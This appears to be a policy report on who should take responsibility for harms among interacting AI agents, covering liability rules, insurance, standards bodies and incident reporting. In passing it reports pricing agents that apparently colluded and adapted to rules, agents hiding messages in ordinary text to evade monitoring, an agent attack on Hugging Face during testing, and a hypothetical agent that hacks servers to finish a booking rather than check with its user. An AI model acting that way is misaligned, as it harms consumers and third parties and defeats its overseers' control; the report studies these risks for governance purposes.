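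Interacting AI agents raise problems of both kinds. When an agent reserves five delivery slots but needs only one, the problem is conduct, and a charge or a rule would suit it. A trusted identity service is a product that becomes more useful as more agents adopt it, so whoever pays for it should not discourage use. A rule may also be needed to get the most careless users to join.

### What an ownerless problem would show

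All three problems were included in the comparison because institutions deal with them, which makes it hard to tell why those institutions arose. Suppose 40 neglected problems had an energetic campaigner and ten of them got an owner, while 20 had no campaigner and five got an owner. The chance was 25% in both groups, so campaigners made no difference. But someone who looked only at the 15 problems with owners would see that ten had campaigners, and might conclude that campaigners were the cause.

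This explanation could be tested on problems that have no owner. If such problems usually lacked an energetic campaigner, an affordable solution or an agency with the power to act, the explanation would be more convincing. A problem that had all three and still had no owner would show that they are not enough. Shiffman and Smith call for comparisons of this kind, between health initiatives with different levels of support. They admit that they could not separate the effects of their own factors or tell which mattered most.

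Shiffman and Smith's main case comes close to the missing comparison. In 1987 the World Bank, WHO and the UN Population Fund launched an initiative to halve the number of women dying in pregnancy and childbirth, then roughly half a million a year, by 2000. Several organisations formed a group to lead it. Twenty years later, nearly everyone Shiffman and Smith interviewed found its political support disappointing. Specialists had disagreed for years about whether to concentrate on emergency care or on prevention and help in the community, which damaged their credibility with politicians. The case suggests that severe harm and a group in charge are not enough to win political support, and that disagreement about the solution can weaken it. But disagreement does not always prevent support, since AIDS work received a great deal of money despite bitter disputes among specialists.

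The three cases also contain parts that nobody looks after. Governments now regulate new satellites, but no one is responsible for removing most old Soviet rocket stages. Countries collect much better data on antibiotics in farm animals than on resistance in the environment. In both examples, the part that was taken on fell under a body that already had authority over it, through satellite licences or national veterinary services. For the neglected part, either no body had authority or the one that did failed to act. Comparing parts of the same case gives better evidence than comparing whole cases, because the parts share much of the same science and politics, but it still doesn't prove that authority caused the difference.

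### How interacting AI systems differ

Ownership is harder for AI because the systems change within months, so an institution can be out of date before it finishes hiring. If developers replace their models every four months, a five-year plan like Britain's for antimicrobial resistance will cover 15 generations of them. Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last. A rule about what an agent must do, such as identify its principal or stop on request, should last longer than one about how a model works. The owner may also have to act faster than people can. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo, calls for monitoring and automatic containment that respond at the speed of AI systems. But speed also helps with corrections. Nobody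 can recall a dead satellite, but a developer can correct every copy of a model that it runs itself within a day.

Agents can also adapt to rules, as Anthropic's pricing agents did when they lost their private channel. Reid and colleagues add that agents could evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary text. The older cases had a milder form of this problem. Bacteria evolve around drugs, and drug companies divided diseases to get under the limit of 200,000 patients. But bacteria adapt without knowing the treatment guidelines, and Congress could leave its limit unchanged for decades and still get useful drugs. An owner for AI interactions would need permanent staff and the power to revise its rules often, which makes the job harder and more expensive. Simple charges may hold up better than detailed rules, since an agent that tries to save money has a reason to respond to a price.

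The harm that agents do to one another is hard to count. SpaceX's Starlink network made 144,404 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to May 2025, according to *The Wicked Problem of Space Debris*, and NASA can count the objects it tracks. But nobody counts empty delivery vans or washing machines that shoppers failed to buy. Credible measures are one of Shiffman and Smith's 11 factors, and without them it is harder to win funding and to judge whether an owner is doing well. Agents leave digital records, which could make counting cheap if companies agreed to combine them. Someone would first have to know which agent belonged to whom, and the infrastructure for identifying and tracking agents is still missing, according to AI Frontiers, a newsletter.

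Perhaps the greatest obstacle is that the victims are scattered. A parent of a child with Tourette syndrome knew what was wrong, lived with it for years and could find other parents. Someone who pays slightly too much because two pricing agents stopped competing will probably never know. Businesses that lose money repeatedly, such as delivery firms and online shops, are more likely to organise, and policymakers may be more willing to listen to them. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced American policymakers' agendas when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics.

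A crisis could bring the victims together. *The Wicked Problem of Space Debris* suggests that serious action on debris may have to wait for a chain of collisions in one part of orbit. But a crisis draws attention to its own cause. One company, OpenAI, was clearly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the obvious response was for it to isolate and monitor its tests better. The attack did little to show why someone should take responsibility for how agents from different companies interact. A disaster involving several developers might show this, but its cause would probably be less clear, which Birkland's research suggests would weaken its effect.

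The concentration of AI development makes ownership easier. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so a small meeting could bring together the developers behind a large share of all agents, much as four space agencies were enough to start the debris committee. One large developer might gain enough from safer interactions to pay for shared work by itself. The same companies could also keep the subject narrow. According to a 2025 study that Signé cites, large technology companies can influence all three of Kingdon's streams by promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. Their power over agents is also limited, because anyone can download an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 and run it without the developer's involvement, and deployers choose the instructions and tools for their own agents. An agreement among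 the leading developers could therefore create a lead institution fairly quickly, but it would not bind everyone whose agents cause harm.

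## Can the law make someone answer for harm between AI systems?

Courts can order a company to pay for harm even if it never joined a safety agreement, and the prospect of paying encourages companies to take care. Both effects are weaker when agents from several companies contribute to a loss, because the injured party may be unable to show whose agent did what. Legislators can make such claims easier to prove and can set rules for how courts divide the loss, but recent AI laws mostly deal with one system at a time.

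### What the injured party must prove

Suppose a landlord uses an agent from company A to cut the energy bills of a building with a cold store. A's agent asks a forecasting agent from company B for the next day's temperature. B's agent answers "35", meaning degrees Celsius, a hot day. A's agent doesn't check the unit before passing the number to company C's agent, which controls the cooling. C's agent reads it as degrees Fahrenheit, just above freezing, and turns the cooling off. A tenant loses food worth $100,000, and the lease rules out a claim against the landlord.

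The tenant has no contract with A, B or C, so the usual claim would be for negligence. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology and media regulator, sets out the requirements. The tenant must show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

It may be hard even to find out which agents took part. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that a coordinating agent may choose the other agents while it works, so no person picked the combination. The landlord may not know that B and C were involved. Agents often leave no usable record of what they told one another. Even with a record, the tenant must be able to link each agent to a company, which requires the trusted identities that open environments lack. Participants in a workshop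 described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* agreed that people have very limited ability to tell who is acting and for whom.

The tenant also has to show which acts caused the loss. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's mistake. Each company's mistake meets that test in this example, because the food would have survived if B had given the unit, A had checked it or C had asked for it. The test works less well when 100 agents overload a booking system that would have failed even if any one of them had stayed away. In such cases, English courts can sometimes hold a party liable for a "material contribution" to the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, discussed this approach in a July 2026 statement on AI (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *New tech old law part 2*, 2026). It saw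 no reason in principle why the approach should not apply to AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

Proving carelessness may require access to a company's code and training data. An agent's written reasoning is easier to read but not always accurate. The lawyers and officials IMDA consulted disagreed about how serious these problems are. Some said courts deal with difficult evidence all the time, while others thought AI was uniquely difficult.

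Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the law generally requires only that a company could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. Company C needed to foresee only that turning off the cooling by mistake could spoil food, not that the mistake would come from confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit.

The tenant has another advantage because food is property, and English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when someone has lost only money. The delivery firm that hired an empty van in the washing-machine case might therefore have no claim, even with perfect records. Many losses caused by booking and pricing agents are also purely financial.

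### Five ways to divide one loss

Suppose a court decides that A was 50% at fault, B 20% and C 30%. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the full $100,000 from any of the three, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If C is bankrupt, A and B have to cover its share. If each company is instead liable only for its own share, the tenant loses whatever C cannot pay.

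Courts can also divide a loss by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but could not tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let the women sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company was liable in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. This was reasonable because the drug was the same whoever made it, so a company's sales roughly matched the risk it had created. Forecasting agents and cooling agents create different risks, so market share is a poor guide to responsibility for the spoiled food. It would suit a case in which one of five nearly identical shopping agents caused a loss and nobody could tell which.

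Srinivasan suggests another option, which is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent (the one that delegates work to the others) is primarily responsible. Company A would have to pay unless it could prove that the fault lay elsewhere. The tenant would not have to trace the whole chain, and A would have a reason to keep records and choose reliable partners.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued instead that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose Company B could label its temperatures for $3,000 a year, while checking units would cost A $6,000 and C $8,000. B would then bear the whole loss, even though the court gave it the smallest share of the fault.

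The table shows what each company ends up paying, in thousands of dollars. It assumes that A, B and C have 55%, 25% and 20% of the relevant sales, and that A has no evidence to rebut the presumption. Under joint and several liability, A and B split C's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault.

| Rule | A, B and C pay if all are solvent | A, B and C pay if C is bankrupt | Loss left with the tenant if C is bankrupt |
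|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 50, 20, 30 | 71, 29, 0 | 0 |
| Shares by fault | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 0 | 30 |
| Shares by market | 55, 25, 20 | 55, 25, 0 | 20 |
| Presumption against the orchestrator | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cheapest avoider pays | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0 |

The rules also differ in how well they prevent accidents. Suppose the chance of this accident is 10% a year, so the expected annual loss is $10,000. If the companies pay in proportion to fault, A expects to pay $5,000 a year, B $2,000 and C $3,000. Each company's share is less than the cost of its own precaution, so none of them acts, even though B could prevent the accident for $3,000. Dividing the loss by market share has the same result here, and so does joint and several liability when everyone is solvent. If B expects to bear the whole loss, it will label its temperatures. If A expects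 to bear it, A will check the units itself or pay B to label them.

Calabresi's rule prevents harm at the lowest cost, but the court has to know what each precaution would have cost. A presumption against the orchestrator requires less information, so it is probably more practical where records are poor. But the orchestrator may be a start-up too small to pay the damages. If A were the bankrupt company, the tenant would get nothing unless the law also allowed a claim against B and C. The presumption would not help in the washing-machine case, where three agents worked for different principals and none delegated to the others.

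The group that IMDA consulted considered making several companies strictly liable, or liable without proof of fault. One of them would compensate the victim first and then recover money from the rest. Opponents objected that this would treat careful companies like careless ones and expose them to unlimited claims. Supporters replied that even careful companies know, when they sell agents, that the agents are unpredictable. A legislature could limit the exposure by capping the amount companies owe, or by making only companies one or two steps away from the harm liable.

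### What American law provides

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law keeps other defences, including arguments about causation and other parties' fault. Company A could not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it could still blame B and C. Srinivasan criticises the law for not settling who is responsible when several companies' systems interact. But California applies joint and several liability to economic losses in property damage cases, so a tenant there could collect the full $100,000 from any company the tenant proved to be at fault.

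Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go beyond their instructions. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the most important gaps are among the developers of AI models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Such a rule is most useful when one model clearly did the damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If models from three developers each contributed, a court would still have to decide how to divide the loss.

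### What European law provides

The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before and after they put AI on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that people cannot sue under the Act itself, although they can sue under other EU laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. These fines may deter companies, but they do not compensate the people harmed.

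The Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and relies on companies further down the chain to manage risks using information from those above them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this may fail for agents, because the information can arrive too late or be too general, and a deployer may be technically unable to monitor or override the agent. Companies that supply the tools agents use may be neither model providers nor system providers, in which case their duties depend mostly on contracts. Company B would fall into this gap if it supplied an ordinary weather service instead of an AI agent.

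The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends partly on the provider's intended use, but an agent's risks can change when someone gives it a new tool or use. Lawmakers have also delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since no single company sees all the interactions between agents, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act.

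The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a stronger claim. Member states had to write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software and AI systems as products and makes their manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of carelessness. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

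These rules address several of the tenant's difficulties, but the tenant could not use them because the Directive protects only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for business. If an agent turned off a family's home freezer, the family could claim for the spoiled food. The shopper who failed to get a washing machine could not claim, because the Directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not disappointment or a missed bargain.

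The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by its withdrawal. Recent incidents have renewed calls for such a law, including for harm agents cause during testing.

### The case for ordinary law

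Many lawyers think existing law can deal with most harm from agents. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that existing law can handle many of the mistakes agents make. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contract and negligence law to govern most AI harm in England, and most of the group that IMDA consulted took a similar view of the common law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, favours small changes to the law over an entirely new system. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, which courts already handle.

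Contracts work well when the parties can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A marketplace, for example, could require every member's agent to label its units and make members pay for breaking the rule. Existing law can also make one organisation pay first. An English hospital that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in it, even if the hospital took every reasonable precaution. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

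A court has already dealt with a costly interaction between two companies' software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange tried to undo the trades as a mistake, but the court held them binding after looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach suits software that follows fixed instructions, but an AI agent may do something that no programmer considered.

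Agency law, which covers people who act for others, is less useful for AI agents than its name suggests. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool rather than a legal agent, because it is not a person, but suggests borrowing the idea of apparent authority. Under that idea, a company is bound when it leads others to believe that someone has authority to act for it. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, replies that the idea is hard to apply because a customer may see a shop and its software as one thing, and even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other. If the software is only a tool, the company using it may be responsible anyway.

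Defenders of ordinary law accept that it has limits. Chesterman thinks the questions get harder when delegation becomes loss of control. IMDA gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to book a popular class at midnight and tells it to check with her before doing anything important. Her details are unavailable because the company that stores them is doing maintenance. The agent considers asking Alice but decides that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it breaks into the company's servers and exposes other people's data. If everyone involved took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails and the victims bear the loss.

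According to Herbosch, AI raises distinctive problems mainly in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. Interactions between several companies' agents are often complex, so ordinary law may work for most disputes about agents but work badly for disputes over these interactions.

### What insurers could add, and what they exclude

If insurance were compulsory, company C's insurer would pay the $30,000 despite C's bankruptcy. Insurers could also charge less to companies that keep good records. An insurer receives claims from many customers, so it might notice before any one of them that the same kind of interaction keeps causing losses.

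To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often it will pay. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI makes foreseeability and causation difficult to judge. Losses may also come all at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a claim every year. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

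Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI under general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Since most agents run on generative models, a business whose policy has such a clause may have no insurance for harm its agent causes.

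Insurers have also begun to sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover may not pay out if every agent performs as its developer intended and the loss comes from how the agents interact.

### The safeguards that lawsuits do not build

If the tenant wins and B begins to label its temperatures with units, B's agent will not cause the same accident again, but other companies' agents will still exchange numbers without units. A common format would prevent the mistake everywhere, but it is a public good, and ordering B to compensate the tenant does not make anyone responsible for designing it.

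Lawsuits also miss small losses. The delivery firm would spend more than $80 suing to recover the $80 it lost on an empty van, so it has little reason to sue. The same interaction could cost thousands of firms $80 each without a single case reaching court.

Holding someone liable for harm involving several companies' agents depends on safeguards those companies share. Srinivasan wants regulators to require verifiable identities for agents and a record whenever one agent hands work to another. The record would show which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. A legislature can order companies to keep such records, but someone still has to decide the format and issue the identities.

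## Who already does part of the work for interacting AI systems?

Standards groups and government agencies have begun to work out how AI agents could identify themselves, and public institutes test the most capable models. Bodies with legal power mostly deal with one company's systems at a time, while those that deal with connections between companies rely on voluntary cooperation. No institution has the job of watching how agents from different companies affect one another.

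### Five tasks

The September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, usefully lists the work. The memo came out of a workshop that the Foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The right-hand column applies each task to the accident in which an agent turned off a cold store because a temperature had no unit.

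| Action | What the memo recommends | In the cold-store accident |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registries of models | The tenant could find out that companies B and C took part |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems | Running the three agents together might have exposed the missing unit |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | A shared service might notice cooling systems turning off on a hot day |
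| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Other customers of company B could check their own agents |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and standards for what governments buy | Company B would gain by labelling its temperatures |

The list overlaps with the five functions that Reid and colleagues found missing from open environments, but it adds tests and incentives. The Cooperative AI Foundation cannot assign these tasks to anyone. It started in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, and it has no right to see companies' records or tell companies what to do. The forty experts who attended the workshop did not settle who should do what. According to the Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), participants in a follow-up seminar on September 10 were still asking which actors were best placed to carry out each action.

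### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One kind of risk was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict and collusion between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Of the experts, 109 said they knew this subject well.

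Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Each expert also chose three risks as top concerns, and multi-agent risks were again outside the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

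The experts gave all 24 risks, including those outside the top five, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These probability estimates are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do.

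The categories may also have pushed multi-agent risks down the list. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Anyone who thinks this way would classify an attack by cooperating agents as a cyberattack rather than a multi-agent risk. Other experts put interaction among their top concerns. One feared that agents would coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than people could step in, and another that people would come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting agents to switch them off. The survey ended eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack might have changed some answers.

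The experts largely agreed on who is responsible. For nearly every risk, they gave high ratings to the developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. The responsibility ratings combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it contributes to the harm.

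Experts disagreed about how responsible infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services and data, are for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues use this as their example of a disagreement that more data would not settle, since it depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes. One expert rated these providers highly responsible because many of the messages between agents and their tools pass through services the providers run. Other parties could therefore press the providers to require authentication for every sensitive request.

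The agreement on developers and governance actors does not identify who specifically should be responsible. "Governance actors" includes every government and standards body in the world, and a developer of general-purpose models has no control over its rivals' agents. Saeri and colleagues recognise that when many actors share responsibility, none may take it, a danger much like Thompson's problem of many hands. They add that the two groups could fail together, because a careful developer falls behind its competitors and is then tempted to lobby for weaker rules. The study's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that some risks may need international coordination. The experts did not rate particular remedies, so the study gives little help in choosing one.

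### Identify

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has the clearest government mandate for work on agents' identities. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

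- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains
- research on the security and identity of agents

The initiative covers interaction between companies' agents, since its aims include agents that work together smoothly. But NIST presents the main danger as a fragmented market in which people are slow to adopt agents. A standard that lets every shopping agent communicate with every retailer would meet the aim of smooth interaction even if it also helped pricing agents match one another's prices.

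NIST first sought comments on agent security, until March 9, and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, until April 2. The law firm Pillsbury reports that CAISI also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. Two posts on identity followed. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for the systems that would manage those identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Eight months after the launch, the work on identity had therefore reached design principles. A standard would still have to follow, and then somebody would have to issue the identities. NIST cannot require companies to use the guidance it publishes.

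Industry has moved faster on the protocols that agents use to communicate. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block an open-source agent called goose. The Linux Foundation had already taken over Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets an agent publish a description of what it does and how others can contact it.

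These protocols deal directly with connections between companies, and the firms that use them have a commercial reason to pay for their maintenance. But a protocol mainly specifies how a message travels. Companies A, B and C could all have used the same protocol and still sent "35" without a unit. The Agentic AI Foundation can change a protocol it hosts, but it can't investigate an accident or punish a company that uses the protocol carelessly.

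Two older bodies could supply much of the technology for identifying AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, and one of its groups has been developing a way for websites to verify which automated program is visiting. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard for digital credentials, which an agent could use to prove that it acts for a particular person. Both rely on people whose employers mostly pay for their time, and neither can require anyone to adopt a standard.

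Voluntary adoption leaves large gaps when several agents take part. Suppose 70% of agents can prove whom they act for, and agents meet at random. Both agents can prove this in 49% of pairs, and all three can in only 34% of chains like the cold store's. Website security had a similar weakness until browser makers began warning users about unencrypted sites. Those companies had no legal authority over websites, but they controlled the browsers that every website needed to reach its users.

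### Evaluate

More public bodies work on evaluation than on any of the other four actions, but they mostly test one model or agent at a time. CAISI does this through voluntary agreements with developers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service announced in July that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, had about £66 million a year in 2025 and employs many technical staff. It has tested leading models before release, but only because developers agreed to give it access. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. It has done more than most such institutes on how AI systems interact, since the Gradient Institute prepared a framework on multi-agent systems for it. That framework is guidance that no company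 has to follow.

These institutes belong to an international network that began in 2024 and includes the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Its members compare methods and sometimes run tests together. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested whether agents leaked private information, helped with fraud or carried out cyberattacks, but they did not put agents from rival companies into the same environment. The network has little or no budget of its own and no power to demand models beyond those its members' governments can get.

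Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* why testing a model before release misses part of the danger. A released model can do more when someone gives it extra computing time, connects it to tools and other agents, or combines it with restricted data. Widespread use can also produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from the model alone. For example, if one model dominates, a subtle flaw in it will appear wherever it is used. In financial markets, one agent's mistake could set off a series of others.

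Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, have reason to know what developers can and cannot test. They want to keep tests of individual models but add rules for the systems that people build on them, the companies that supply them, cloud services, and dealings between agents. They concede that some of the practical, legal and technical obstacles may be insurmountable.

One such obstacle is the number of combinations. If 20 companies each supply one agent, an institute can test them all individually with 20 tests, but there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each company may update its agent several times a year. An evaluator would have to choose the combinations most likely to cause harm, which requires knowing which agents interact in practice, and no public body has that information.

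Better tests of individual agents would still help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends testing several agents together in a closed environment and training each agent to cooperate and to avoid collusion, coercion and deception. A developer can do that training alone, but it needs access to other companies' agents for the joint tests, and it has little reason to pay for tests that mostly benefit its competitors' customers.

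### Monitor

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers to obtain information. It is part of the European Commission, which funds it, and it supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale. The Commission can fine the provider. The Act's code of practice also calls for providers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release.

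But a provider mainly sees what its own model does. Suppose ten providers each have agents that together cancel 40 delivery slots an hour at the same firm, and each provider investigates only when its own agents cancel more than 100. The firm loses 400 slots an hour, but nobody investigates. The AI Office could discover the pattern by combining reports from all ten, as Gardhouse and colleagues have suggested, but the Act does not make this an ongoing task.

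The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the leading developers have to a shared channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund it and agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In principle, they could also warn one another about harmful interactions among AI systems. But the forum excludes most companies that deploy agents. Members decide what to disclose, and their customers have no right to see what they share.

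In January 2026 Singapore's regulator IMDA published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agentic AI. It advises them to limit what their agents can do, keep named people accountable, test and monitor the agents, and explain to users how to use them responsibly. An organisation that follows this advice should notice sooner when its own agent misbehaves, but it would still learn little about the other agents involved.

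### Report

In October 2026 three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives ten practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests agents. The agencies were NIST, through its AI centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A September executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

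Three of the ten practices concern reporting. A company should coordinate with those affected by an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices also cover keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking that agents are contained before restarting them. All of these practices would have been useful in the attack on Hugging Face, but they are voluntary.

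They also cover only incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that break the operator's limits or security measures. The agents in the washing-machine case only followed their instructions, so there would have been no incident to report under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use.

European law requires providers of highly capable general-purpose models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A single empty delivery van falls far below that threshold, even if the same interaction between AI systems empties thousands of vans. Volunteers fill a little of the gap. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public reports of harm, but only harm that somebody has noticed and written about.

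Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes central incident reporting, model registries and unique IDs for AI systems. It suggests building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and on the Hiroshima process, in which companies describe their safety practices to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both would provide an existing forum for this work, but Tech Policy Press recognises that their members would first need to agree on principles for multi-agent systems.

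### Incentivise

Courts and EU fines already give companies some reason to take care. In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

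Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the auditors will start without shared criteria. An auditor working inside a company could learn far more than an outside researcher, but the commitments concern that company's own controls. Auditors could correctly find that each of the six companies manages its agents well and still miss what happens when those agents interact. The standards could reduce this problem if they required all six companies to keep compatible records of their dealings with outside agents.

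On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Negotiators could choose to include incidents between companies' agents, but the compact has no text, staff or money yet. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The AI Security Institute may therefore have to wait for legal powers.

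The United Nations agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Like the panel on antimicrobial resistance, the AI panel can assemble evidence but cannot require anyone to act on it. It could study how agents interact, and countries that distrust American or European institutions might take its conclusions seriously.

### What each body has to work with

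The EU's AI Office is the only body in the table with legal power over developers. It is also one of the bodies that deal mostly with individual models.

| Body | Mandate | Money | Information | Power to compel | Interaction between companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and its AI centre | Standards, guidance and tests | US federal budget | What companies agree to share | None | Yes, in work on identity and protocols |
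| Agentic AI Foundation | Look after shared protocols | Member companies | Public code and members' experience | None | Yes, for technical connections |
| IETF and W3C | Internet and web standards | Fees, sponsors and participants' employers | What participants contribute | None | Yes, for technical formats |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Models that developers share | None | Mostly individual models |
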